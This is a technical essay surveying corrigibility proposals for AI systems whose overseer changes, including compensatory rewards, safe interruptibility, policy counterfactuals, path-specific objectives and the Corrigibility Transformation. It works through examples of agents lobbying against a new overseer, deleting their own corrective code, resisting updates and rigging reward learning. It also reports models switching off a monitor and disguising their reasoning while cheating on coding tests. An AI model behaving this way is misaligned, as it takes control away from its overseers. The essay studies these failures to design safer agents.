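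The agent lobbied when one round of lobbying delayed the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps. It did not lobby when its power to delay the update was 0.3 steps or less per round, or 1 step or more. Holtman finds it encouraging that the most powerful agents didn't lobby, but a single toy world is weak evidence of a trend.

In a handover, the agent would imagine that B has taken over but that it still serves A. The board would presumably cut off a system that kept serving A, so serving A might be worth only 20 points in the imagined future, instead of 100. The payment then makes B worth 20 to the agent, while A is worth 100 for as long as A really stays, so the agent lobbies to keep A.

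Armstrong's rule has the same weakness, because E(u | u → u) is also the expected value of u in a world where someone ordered the change and it failed. He notes that in social situations such a world may differ from one where nobody ordered the change. Soares and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by averaging over cases where A actually keeps the job, but it is undefined when B is certain to take over.

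### Deleting the payment

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting its corrective reward. Just before B takes over, the agent expects 100 points whatever its prospects under B, because the payment cancels them. It will also pursue B's goals afterwards with or without the payment. It therefore has no reason to delete the payment, but it would do so for any small benefit.

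Deletion does more damage when another handover is due. The compensation for C's arrival keeps the agent from lobbying while B is in charge. But while the agent serves A, it gives no weight to B's year, so it will remove the code for later compensation if doing so saves 1 point in year 1. B then inherits an agent that can score 45 a year under C but only 30 under B, so the agent will try to bring C in early. This is the failure Theorem 6 describes, applied to the agent's own code.

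Their suggested remedy is to subtract slightly less than the full value of the new reward:

V(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′)

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the payment for moving from A to B is 100 − 0.99 × 60 = 40.6, which leaves the agent with a stake of 0.6 points in doing well under B. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes, but they don't prove it.

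Such a stake protects very little. In the earlier example of the handover software, the agent loses 1 point under A by doing maintenance and saves 59 points under B. Even if B were certain to take over, the agent would do the maintenance only if ε were above about 0.017.

The adjustment also gives the agent a slight gain from handovers. This is harmless for a single change at a fixed time, which is the case Armstrong and O'Rourke consider, but not when the agent can influence how often overseers change. If the board replaced A with B and soon brought A back, the agent's compensation would be 40.6 points for the first change and 60 − 0.99 × 100 = −39 points for the second. The agent would be under A again with 1.6 more points, so it would gain from persuading the board to repeat the exchange.

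### Recalculating the payment

Compensation has to change as the agent's prospects change, which creates a dilemma that Arbital attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors on *Corrigibility*. The agent's utility function can contain either the current compensation amount alone or also the rule for recalculating it, and both options cause problems.

If the agent uses only today's compensation figure, it disagrees with its future self. In the earlier example, a new contract will raise the agent's prospects under A from 100 to 130 and leave its prospects under B at 60, so the compensation is 40 today and will be 70 tomorrow.

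- By today's figure, B will be worth 100 tomorrow, 30 less than A. Today's agent therefore wants tomorrow's agent to lobby for A, which it values at 119, against 115 for leaving the appointment alone.
- By tomorrow's figure, A and B will both be worth 130, so tomorrow's agent won't lobby.

Today's agent would give up as many as 4 points to prevent the recalculation.

This conflict depends on how an agent judges a future in which its goals have changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have then, so it would welcome any recalculation that raised its score. An ignorant agent plans as though its goals couldn't change, so it wouldn't foresee the recalculation. A realistic agent foresees the change and judges the result by its present goals, so it would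 block the recalculation. The paper finds that only realistic agents perform well when they can modify themselves.

If the utility function contains the rule for recalculating compensation, the agent approves of every new figure. But recalculation also compensates the agent for any harm to its prospects under B, as it did for the neglected handover software. According to Arbital, the agent then behaves as if it cared only about its first goal. Arbital's rule of thumb is never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

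Corrective rewards have this second problem because the agent knows that it will calculate each payment at the handover. It therefore lost no points by deleting C's archive. If the second payment had been fixed at −15, the deletion would have left the agent with 116 points instead of 150.

### Interruptions that need no payment

Some learning systems need no corrective reward when a human merely interrupts them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

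Q-learning, a standard method, has this property if the agent explores enough. The agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. To update an entry, it adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the best action available next, even if a human then forces it to do something else. This makes Q-learning an "off-policy" method, which can learn the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by making Sarsa use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

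Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, explains the result with a general formula for the corrective reward:

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

R₀ and π₀ are the old reward and behaviour, and R₁ and π₁ are the new ones. An interruption changes only the behaviour, so R₀ = R₁. An off-policy learner's value estimates don't depend on the behaviour it follows, so its estimates under the old and new behaviour are equal and the compensatory reward is zero.

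This would cover a handover from A to an overseer, B, who shares A's goals but takes manual control more often. A Q-learner wouldn't learn to prefer A for being laxer, which removes part of the bias towards lax overseers. If B were strict in some other way, such as cutting the robot's battery allowance, the best available action would be worth less and the bias would return.

The payment is also no longer zero if B changes the reward. Suppose the robot's best task earns 1 point under A and 0.6 under B. The values in its table are then lower for situations where B is in charge. This lowers the entries for actions that tend to bring B in, so the robot learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the human has already designed a correct reward, so their theorems don't apply here.

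They also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, because the agent should prepare for these. They suggest this may need a completely different solution. Many handovers are also scheduled in advance, which raises the same difficulty.

Arbital argues that the result is unlikely to extend to much more capable systems. Its reasoning is that Q-learners are easy to interrupt because they cannot conceive of an interruption, while an artificial general intelligence probably could.

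### Several agents with separate overseers

When a company runs several AI systems, one can gain from an intervention in another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam no longer dares to brake, even on snow.

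Q-learning doesn't prevent this if each car observes only its own actions, because each then learns from the other's interrupted behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that suitable learning rules do prevent it if every agent can observe all the agents' actions. Otherwise, the agents need a signal when an interruption occurs, so that they can leave the affected experience out of their learning. This is practical for a few seconds of braking, but after a permanent handover the agents might have to ignore everything that followed.

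Armstrong's 2019 post adapts the example to corrective rewards. Two racing cars train on a track with patches of ice. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely, and a corrective reward makes up for the car's loss. Each car is therefore indifferent to its own interruptions but still benefits when the other is interrupted. Car 2 learns to force Car 1 onto the ice, which raises Car 2's chance of winning from 40 to 100 per cent.

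Armstrong's solution gives every agent a corrective reward whenever any agent's goal changes. If a win is worth 1 point, Car 1 receives 0.6 when its controller brakes it, and Car 2 loses 0.6. Their expected scores stay at 0.6 and 0.4. In a company, a purchasing system that competes with a sales system for budget might try to get the sales system a stricter overseer, so the purchasing system would need a corrective reward every time the sales system got a new overseer.

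In the comments, David Manheim objects that the designer needs to know a great deal about all the agents to calculate this compensation, so agents that join later could break the indifference. Suppose a third car enters the race. Car 2 now wins 30 per cent of the time, or 50 per cent if Car 1's controller brakes Car 1. The designer should therefore deduct 0.2 from Car 2's reward when the controller brakes Car 1. If the deduction stays at 0.6, Car 2 loses 0.4 overall and has a reason to keep Car 1 off the ice. Manheim adds that a designer who can compute another agent's reward function could plausibly hijack that agent.

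Earlier in the exchange, Armstrong had replied that mutual indifference has to be specifically designed for, and that his design does this. That is a good answer for a fixed group of agents. But a company that keeps an AI system through several overseers will probably add other systems along the way, and each addition would require new calculations for all the systems.

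## Rewards based on who would have been appointed without the AI's influence

With compensation, the agent can still influence an appointment, but the result is worth the same to it whoever is appointed. Other methods base the agent's reward on something it can't influence, such as who would have been appointed if the agent hadn't intervened.

### The wristband robot

An event is unriggable if its probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and riggable otherwise. The concert robot, which earns points by serving drinks to people with wristbands, shows how riggable events affect an agent's judgement. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that half of the visitors are adults and that the robot can tell correctly from a visitor's looks two-thirds of the time. A human checks 1 per cent of visitors, corrects any wrong wristband and deducts a point for the mistake.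 The robot also loses a point if it asks for ID or serves a visitor without a wristband.

If the robot judges honestly, it is wrong about a third of visitors, so it loses 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 of a point on average. It gains 1/2 a point on average because half the visitors end up with wristbands, for a total of 149/300, or about 0.5. If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches a mistake with 1 visitor in 200. It loses a point on that visitor and gains one on each of the other 199, for an average of 99/100. With the other figures unchanged, judging honestly would score higher only if humans checked more than three-quarters of visitors.

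An AI that helps to choose its own overseer could be in the same position. Suppose it vets a candidate to run a new department. If it approves the candidate, the department opens and the AI earns a point for its work there. If it rejects the candidate, the department doesn't open and the AI can't earn that point. If auditors check one case in 100 and the other figures are the same as in the concert example, the AI approves everyone. It does this because it can earn the later point only if somebody gets the job, not because it prefers unqualified overseers.

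### Learning who the overseer is

An agent may also have to learn whose goals it should serve, and it can rig what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a child who should be a doctor. The child's ability to manipulate the answer depends on what the parents would say.

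| What the child knows | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent only reveals a fact about the world |
| Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable: the odds are the same with either parent, but the child chooses whose answer counts |
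| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable: the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask |

A company's personnel office might still list A as the AI's overseer while the board secretary lists B. If the AI serves whoever is named by the first official it asks, it can choose its overseer by choosing which official to ask first.

An agent with a riggable process may even accept a loss that is certain under every goal it might end up with. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother loses a point whichever career is right. A banker would score 9 after asking the mother and 10 after asking the father, while a doctor would score 0 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because this makes it a banker with 9 points instead of a doctor with 1.

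Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens with an unriggable process. Suppose one policy is certain to beat another under every candidate reward function. Then each function has a threshold that the better policy always exceeds and the worse one always falls below. If the process is unriggable, the average function the agent learns is the same under both policies, so the average threshold is too, and the agent prefers the better policy. They also prove a converse, that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy leads to a sure loss.

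The researchers then trained simple learning agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. The agents lost 0.1 points for each step, and the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.
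- When both would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. While it hadn't asked, it counted each career as half right, so it went for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the correct reward, it scored −0.1.
- When the answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but scored 2.45 on average by the correct reward.

The second result is the most worrying for handovers. If an AI learns of a new overseer by opening a message, and expects a lower score after reading it, the AI has a reason not to open it.

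Unriggability is also too weak on its own. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent playing chess is rewarded for White winning or for Black winning, and the agent plays the matching side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. Each reward still has an even chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, an AI waiting for a random draw to appoint A or B could swap their instruction files.

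Uninfluenceable processes rule this out, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it is running. A handover is meant to be such a modification.

### Serving the counterfactual winner

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. The agent gains nothing by doing this if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on.

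Armstrong and O'Rourke call their version of this the policy counterfactual. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent estimates the probability, q, that A would have got the job if the agent had followed that policy from the start. Its reward is then

q × U_A + (1 − q) × U_B

The agent can learn more about q, for example by finding out that one voter had already decided on B. But it can't change q, because q depends only on the initial state and the default policy.

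The default policy doesn't have to be good. Armstrong and O'Rourke use "always ask for ID" for the concert robot, which would score −1 per visitor. But a robot that always asked would give wristbands to all the adults and nobody else, so a visitor "would have had a wristband" exactly when they are an adult. The robot then gives both wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults.

Choosing a default is harder for an appointment. Doing nothing, the obvious choice, could itself affect who is appointed. If the AI already runs the payroll, doing nothing would leave the staff unpaid, and A might lose the job as a result. The forecast also gets harder with each handover. By the third election, the agent would have to work out who would be in charge of a hypothetical version of the company.

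### An election changed by routine work

Suppose shareholders elect the AI's overseer, and the AI's default policy is only to keep the accounts. Under this policy, candidate A would have had a 90 per cent chance of winning. But during a routine stock check, the AI finds that half the goods in a warehouse are missing. It reports this, as it should, and the shareholders elect candidate B.

The AI's reward is still 0.9 × U_A + 0.1 × U_B. B now orders it to close the warehouse, which is worth 10 points by B's goals and −2 by A's. The AI values closure at 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, so it keeps the warehouse open. B holds the office but doesn't control the AI, because no instruction from B can change who would have won. The AI would obey this order only if A's chance of winning under the default had been below about 83 per cent.

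Armstrong and O'Rourke concede this limit, writing that the method isn't useful if humans are to control the agent through the event in the real world rather than a counterfactual one. A fuller default that included stock checks would have solved the problem here, but the designer can't list every useful thing the AI might do. If the default were whatever the AI actually does, the AI could again rig the event.

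The AI may also still lobby. Suppose A would certainly have won under the default, so the AI serves A's goals whoever actually wins, but the real contest is even. If B would block so much of A's programme that the AI could score only 60 by A's goals, compared with 100 if A won, the AI lobbies for A, as in the original lobbying example. The policy counterfactual fixes the AI's goal, but the real overseer still decides how freely the AI can pursue it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, note that earlier work of this kind assumes that whatever sets the reward has no direct effect on the rest of the world, which is clearly false of an overseer with a budget.

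*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a related problem for an AI that serves one person whose preferences change. One of the eight objectives it compares scores the AI by the preferences the person would have had without it. In the paper's example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. Without the AI, he would keep wanting this but never act on it. An AI scored by that preference pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one. Similarly, if A's goals favoured a merger that put B in charge, an AI scored by A's goals would help arrange the merger and then keep serving A.

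### A lottery for one term in a hundred

Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual is meant to give the actual overseer control. In the concert example, the robot's reward for serving drinks counts only for visitors whose ID a human has checked. The check also corrects the visitor's wristband, whatever the robot did, so the robot gains nothing at the bar by handing out extra wristbands. It usually can't tell who has been checked, so it serves anyone with a wristband and refuses anyone without one.

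Suppose shareholders vote on who oversees the AI, but for one term in 100 a lottery overrides their vote and picks A or B with equal probability. The company draws and seals the lottery results before it turns the AI on. Only the lottery terms count towards the AI's reward, and the AI doesn't know which terms those are.

Before an election, each candidate has a 1 in 200 chance of taking office through the lottery. With the scores from the lobbying example:

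- Without lobbying, the AI expects 100/200 + 60/200 = 0.8.
- With lobbying, it expects 95/200 + 55/200 = 0.75.

The AI doesn't lobby, although lobbying could change the result in the other 99 terms. Once B takes office, the AI knows that the lottery didn't pick A. It can earn a reward only if the lottery picked B, so it serves B and closes the warehouse. It also maintains the handover software, because maintaining it is worth 0.79 to the AI and neglecting it is worth 0.5.

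This approach resembles the fixed weights discussed earlier, but the AI can't choose which events go with which overseer, because the company seals the draw in advance. The result depends on four conditions.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The AI can't influence the draw. | The AI maintains the computer that generates the random numbers. |
| Whoever the lottery picks takes office, whatever the AI does. | The AI persuades the winner to decline the post. |
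| The AI's score under each overseer doesn't depend on whether the lottery filled the term. | Overseers picked by lottery get smaller budgets, so the AI plans for small budgets in every term. |
| The AI can never be certain that the lottery did not fill the term. | Someone publishes the list of lottery terms. |

The last two conditions are fragile because the AI has no stake in what happens during ordinary terms. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some unriggable event happens acts as if that event were impossible. Here, the AI acts as if the lottery filled every term. It would sign a contract that gained 1 point in a lottery term and lost a million points in an ordinary one.

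Dismissals are a particular difficulty. If the company can dismiss an overseer picked by lottery, the AI may be able to cause the dismissal, which breaks the second condition. If the company can dismiss only elected overseers, the fourth condition fails at the first dismissal, because the AI then knows that the term doesn't count and has no reason to do anything for the replacement. The scheme therefore seems to need fixed terms without dismissals, which most companies would find hard to accept.

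The scheme is also demanding because the company must occasionally let chance choose the AI's overseer. With four-year terms, the lottery would fill a given post about once in 400 years. An agent that plans from an accurate model could cope with such rare lotteries, but one that learns from its rewards would have almost no examples to learn from.

### Ignoring effects on who is in charge

Farquhar and colleagues propose protecting part of the world from the agent's planning. They call a state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. Their paper doesn't discuss overseers, but one of their reasons for protecting a state would apply to overseers too. They compare this protection to asking judges to apply the law as it stands, ignoring the political consequences.

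The agent maximises a path-specific objective, which counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate state. With the overseer's identity as the delicate state, the agent would evaluate each action in three steps:

1. It forecasts who would be in charge at each later date if it took a default action now.
2. It works out how the action would change everything else, such as profits and equipment, while holding the overseers to that forecast.
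3. It calculates its score from the combination.

In a demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

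This adaptability would help in a handover because the AI makes a new forecast for each decision, starting from the current overseer. Once B has won the election, the forecast starts with B, and the AI closes the warehouse when B tells it to. The method also discourages lobbying when B is a strict overseer. If the forecast gives A and B even odds, lobbying is worth 75 and leaving the election alone is worth 80, whether B's score is lower because of B's goals or B's restrictions.

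Whether the AI prepares for B depends on the forecast and on what the designer protects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the forecast by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming that it won't change. The table shows the first and last of these methods for the handover software, with even odds in the simulated forecast.

| Forecast | Protected variable | Maintenance | Neglect |
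|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | Either | 99 | 100 |
| A or B, at even odds | Who formally holds the post | 79 | 50 |
| A or B, at even odds | Who has effective control | 79 | 80 |

In the last row, neglecting maintenance does harm by keeping B from gaining control, and the objective ignores effects of that kind. The AI evaluates its choices as if B had full control despite the broken software, so it skips the maintenance and saves one point. The designer should therefore protect the formal appointment and use a forecast that gives B a realistic chance of being appointed.

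### The causal assumptions

The designer needs a causal model that separates the overseer's identity from everything else the agent affects. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide a real setting this way. The designer must also be able to observe the delicate state. A formal appointment is easier to observe than a person's beliefs, but informal influence over a board would be hard to observe.

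Even with the right model, experiments can't measure the objective beyond a single step. Suppose the AI's work this quarter raises profits, which adds to its score directly and also affects whom the shareholders elect. To leave out the second effect, the AI needs to know what would happen if its score reflected the higher profits but the shareholders voted as if profits hadn't changed. No real company is ever in that condition, so nobody can observe the answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that a designer can calculate it in a simulation or approximate it with further assumptions. A comment on the forum post *counterfactual control incentives* points to *Counterfactual Planning*, a paper that extends a similar construction from agents that take one action to agents that take many.

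The agent can also change who is in charge without having a motive to. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) calls the broader tendency an impact incentive, which covers predictable side effects of the best behaviour as well as deliberate control. For example, an AI that writes a company newsletter may earn points for readership. If scandals about B attract readers, the AI prints them, and A keeps winning elections even though the AI's objective doesn't mention elections.

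Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulation where users become more interested in the topics a recommendation system shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, so removing the incentive was not enough to stop the drift. An election that already withstands pressure from many sides may be fairly stable, but a small board that gets all its information from the AI probably isn't.

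A stricter rule would also forbid side effects. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that requires the AI to let a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is doing nothing. Applied to appointments, the rule would have stopped the AI from reporting the missing stock, because the report changed the result.

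## Treating a handover as an update the AI could have refused at no cost

An agent spends resources on protecting its goal only if it can't keep the goal with fewer. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore lets the agent refuse any change to its goal without losing anything. The method scores each action by what it would achieve if the agent did refuse, then adds a small bonus for accepting. The paper does not discuss rival overseers, so applying the method to them goes beyond the published results.

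### Constructing the new goal

The original goal, G, consists of a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Q_G(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects, by G's standards, if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The transformation has four steps:

1. Pay the agent Q_G(s, a) for choosing a, and set its discount factor to zero. The agent now cares only about its next payment, but that payment already reflects the whole future, so it chooses the same actions as before.
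2. Split every action into two versions. In a₀ the agent refuses any update that arrives during the action, and in a₁ it accepts.
3. Pay both versions the value of a₀.
4. Add a bonus, δ, to the payment for a₁.

The new reward is therefore

- R_C = Q_G(s, a₀) if the agent refuses updates
- R_C = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts them

The forecast Q_G(s, a₀) assumes that the agent would go on refusing updates and pursuing G.

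Suppose the agent has A's goals, and B will replace them if the board appoints B. Ordinary work scores 100 by A's goals if the agent keeps them and 20 if B replaces them. Lobbying for A subtracts 5 points in either case and raises A's chance of being appointed from 0.5 to 0.8. With a bonus of 1 point, the four options compare as follows.

| | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
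|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Work, accept updates | 60 | 101 |
| Lobby, refuse updates | 95 | 95 |
| Lobby, accept updates | 79 | 96 |

An agent that couldn't refuse B's update would compare 60 with 79 and lobby. If it had its original goal and could refuse without penalty, it would work and then ignore B. With the new goal, it works and accepts B's update. It also has no reason to help B, because it receives the bonus whether or not an update arrives.

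### What the paper proves

The theorems concern updates that arrive through a designated channel, which the designer can define as broadly or narrowly as they like. In the paper, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates through this channel left its goal unchanged in some or all situations. An agent with such a goal never acts to avoid an update.

The first of Theorem 1's two claims is that the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible. A goal is basic if its reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. The claim holds because every compensation term is calculated as if the agent refuses updates. Making the updates harmless would therefore not change any of these terms, so the best actions stay the same.

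The second claim is that, until an update signal arrives, an agent with the new goal performs as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. This requires the world to respond to the agent's actions the same way whatever its goal. Companies may break this condition by giving more resources to an AI that follows its current overseer. The paper predicts that violations will favour the new goal, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

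The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds that the new goal performs as well as any corrigible goal can. It also shows that the agent will let humans override an action midway.

According to a footnote to the first version, the transformation doesn't discourage the AI from preventing updates when it can do so without giving anything up. The footnote's advice to designers is to make sure the AI has to give something up to disrupt the channel. Compensation has the same weakness.

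### Experiments in small worlds

The paper tests the transformation on neural networks in two gridworlds, simple worlds made of square tiles. In the first, an agent must cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile has a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. Only one of the tiles is a designated shutdown channel. The agent can press a button to disable either tile, and most versions of the agent can also refuse a designated shutdown without penalty. The agent is meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept any shutdown from the other.

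In the second gridworld, an agent earns points for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit has a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update, after which the agent picks only ripe fruit. The agent should ignore the supervision when choosing fruit and accept the update if it comes.

The comparison covers a standard learning method, two versions with an extra reward for accepting updates, and one that can't refuse them. The first world had 64 training runs and the second had 32.

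| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Accepted new goal, plentiful fruit | Accepted new goal, scarce fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4% | 10.9% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6.3% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Standard | 6.3% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Unable to refuse | 0.0% | 62.5% | 30.0% | 64.5% |

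The tile sends a shutdown signal only 90 per cent of the time, so 89.1 per cent is close to the maximum. When both tiles were already disabled, the transformed agent reached its goal in every run.

The last row is the most relevant to handovers. An agent that has to obey every update tries to avoid receiving one, as in Carey's game. In the world with plentiful fruit, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits and 5.15 unsupervised, unripe ones. A company that simply forces its AI to obey B could expect the AI to work against B's appointment. The large reward caused the opposite problem: the agent often passed over a ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised one, although it didn't learn to head straight for an update.

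These results show that small networks can learn the new goal. But the agents could not influence who sent the updates or what the updates contained, and their training began with demonstrations of good routes in the first world. The results are preliminary, according to the paper.

A third experiment tested language models without training them. Three models received 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, and were told to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning. When the models could switch the monitor off, Kimi-K2.5 did so in 87.5 per cent of problems, GPT-OSS-120B in 32.8 per cent and GLM-5-Turbo in all of them. A prompt based on the transformation cut these rates to 3.1 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 and zero for the other two. The rate at which Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise its reasoning fell from 46.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

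This experiment is weak evidence for the transformation. The new prompt instructed the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but "without actually disabling the monitor", and it omitted the earlier instruction to avoid getting caught, so the models may only have been following instructions. The experiment also concerned monitoring, which is a different power from changing an agent's goal.

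### Rival candidates for one channel

Suppose the designated channel is an account, and the board gives the password to whomever it appoints. The agent's compensatory rewards are calculated as if it refuses every update from this account, so the contents of those updates don't affect its expected utility. If candidates A and B differ only in the goals they would install, Theorem 1 implies that the agent won't give anything up to get one appointed over the other.

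This method has advantages over compensation. Nobody has to work out what B is worth to the agent, and one rule covers all 15,504 possible boards. The method also works when B is certain to take over. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the transformation, explains that when shutdown is certain, predictions conditional on avoiding it become strange because they rest on whatever tiny probability remains. With this method, the agent has an actual option to refuse, so it can predict what would happen if it did.

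The agent also loses the extra incentive that compensation gave it to make A lenient. In the earlier example, the persuasion campaign subtracted 5 points whoever got the job and added 8 if A stayed. If the agent would score 100 under B without the campaign, the transformed agent expects 0.5 × 103 + 0.5 × 95 = 99 from running it at even odds, so it doesn't run it. It runs the campaign only if A's chance of staying is above 62.5 per cent, as the agent with no compensation does.

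Whether the agent accepts later handovers depends on the goal the new overseer installs. If B gives the agent an ordinary goal, the agent no longer receives a bonus for accepting updates and has a reason to resist a handover to C. An overseer who wanted to keep the job could do this deliberately. The agent wouldn't object beforehand, because its rewards are calculated as if B's update never takes effect. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that designers must decide who may make updates and which ones. A channel that accepted only transformed goals would prevent this, but deciding who counts as authorised is a separate problem.

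### Budgets and restrictions

Refusing B's goals doesn't protect the agent from B's other powers. Suppose B would cut the AI's budget, so that it could score only 70 by A's goals even if it kept them. Before the bonus, the agent compares:

- Without lobbying, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85.
- With lobbying, 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = 89.

The agent therefore lobbies for A. If B wins anyway, the agent accepts B's goals at once. It refrains from lobbying only if B's budget and restrictions would change its score by less than about 16.7 points. The 2015 compensation formula would have compensated for this change, because it includes every source of difference between the agent's scores under A and B.

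The agent could also have a reason to lobby if B could use those powers to enforce an update. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* acknowledges that the agent still has a reason to resist changes made through improper channels, such as someone cutting its power, but suggests that this reason weakens if the agent expects people to try the proper channels first. However, the agent's payments are calculated as if it refuses updates made through the proper channels, and B might well respond to a refusal by cutting the power. If that left the agent with 20 points by A's goals, it would again compare 60 with 79 and lobby. Holtman's agent had a similar difficulty when people reacted badly to its imagined disobedience.

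A designer could try to let the agent refuse each power without penalty. Hudson (2025), in *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, does this for monitoring. The agent can override a monitor without penalty, for example by rewriting its report or blocking its decision to alert a human. The reward is calculated as if the agent does override the monitor, and a bonus then makes it leave the monitor alone. With this second transformation, a stricter monitor would no longer count against B. However, Hudson notes that the agent has no incentive to help the monitor understand what it sees.

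This would be harder to do for budgets. The agent needs a working option to refuse, so the company would have to build an AI that could keep its funding after B had cut it. Few companies would want that, even if the AI received a bonus for not using the option.

The agent could also mislead the board about B to protect its budget. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues for reducing corrigibility to its minimum, which it takes to be not resisting goal changes. In a forum comment, Max Harms notes that the 2015 paper also required an agent not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and asks how that fits with treating shutdown as the whole of corrigibility. The question is pressing for handovers because an agent could accept every update and still lie about who should send them.

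### Bets on the appointment and bets on the update

Compensation distorts an agent's bets when boards dismiss overseers for failure. The transformation avoids this because the transformed agent considers every case, not only those where A stays, and assumes only that it refuses updates. Refusing an update from A's replacement doesn't undo an accident, so the agent values the risky plan at −89.2 and chooses the safe one. In the coin example, the agent gains nothing by building the arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, because tails is worth 0 even if the agent refuses to shut down.

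This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof about Northland and Southland. The transformed agent makes sensible bets about who gets the job, but it isn't indifferent to the appointment in general. If sending the courier to one candidate allows a better bet, it sends the courier, even if this changes who wins.

The agent still misvalues bets on whether it will be updated. Suppose a contract gives the agent 10 points if it still has A's goals at the end of the year and takes away 1,000 if it doesn't. The agent values this contract at 10 because it assumes it will refuse any new goal. If there is an even chance that B takes over and updates it, the contract's expected value is actually −495. For the same reason, if A had only a week left in charge, the agent would still sign a five-year lease that suited only A's goals.

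### Maintenance and subagents

The preservation failure also recurs. An agent that assumes it would refuse B's instructions gives no weight to B's loss of access, so it neglects the handover software to save a point. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because neglecting the software would be the best action even if updates changed nothing.

*Human Control* requires that an agent shut down on request, keep the human informed and make sure its shutdown will do no harm. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that its transformation addresses only the first of these and leaves the others to the goal that the designer transforms. A's goals would therefore still have to include looking after the software.

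*Defining corrigible and useful goals* suggests many overlapping signals, including a dead man's switch that triggers an update if someone disrupts another channel. The agent would still neglect the software, but the fault would shut the agent down instead of leaving it working for A. This is safer, although B would take over an AI that had shut down.

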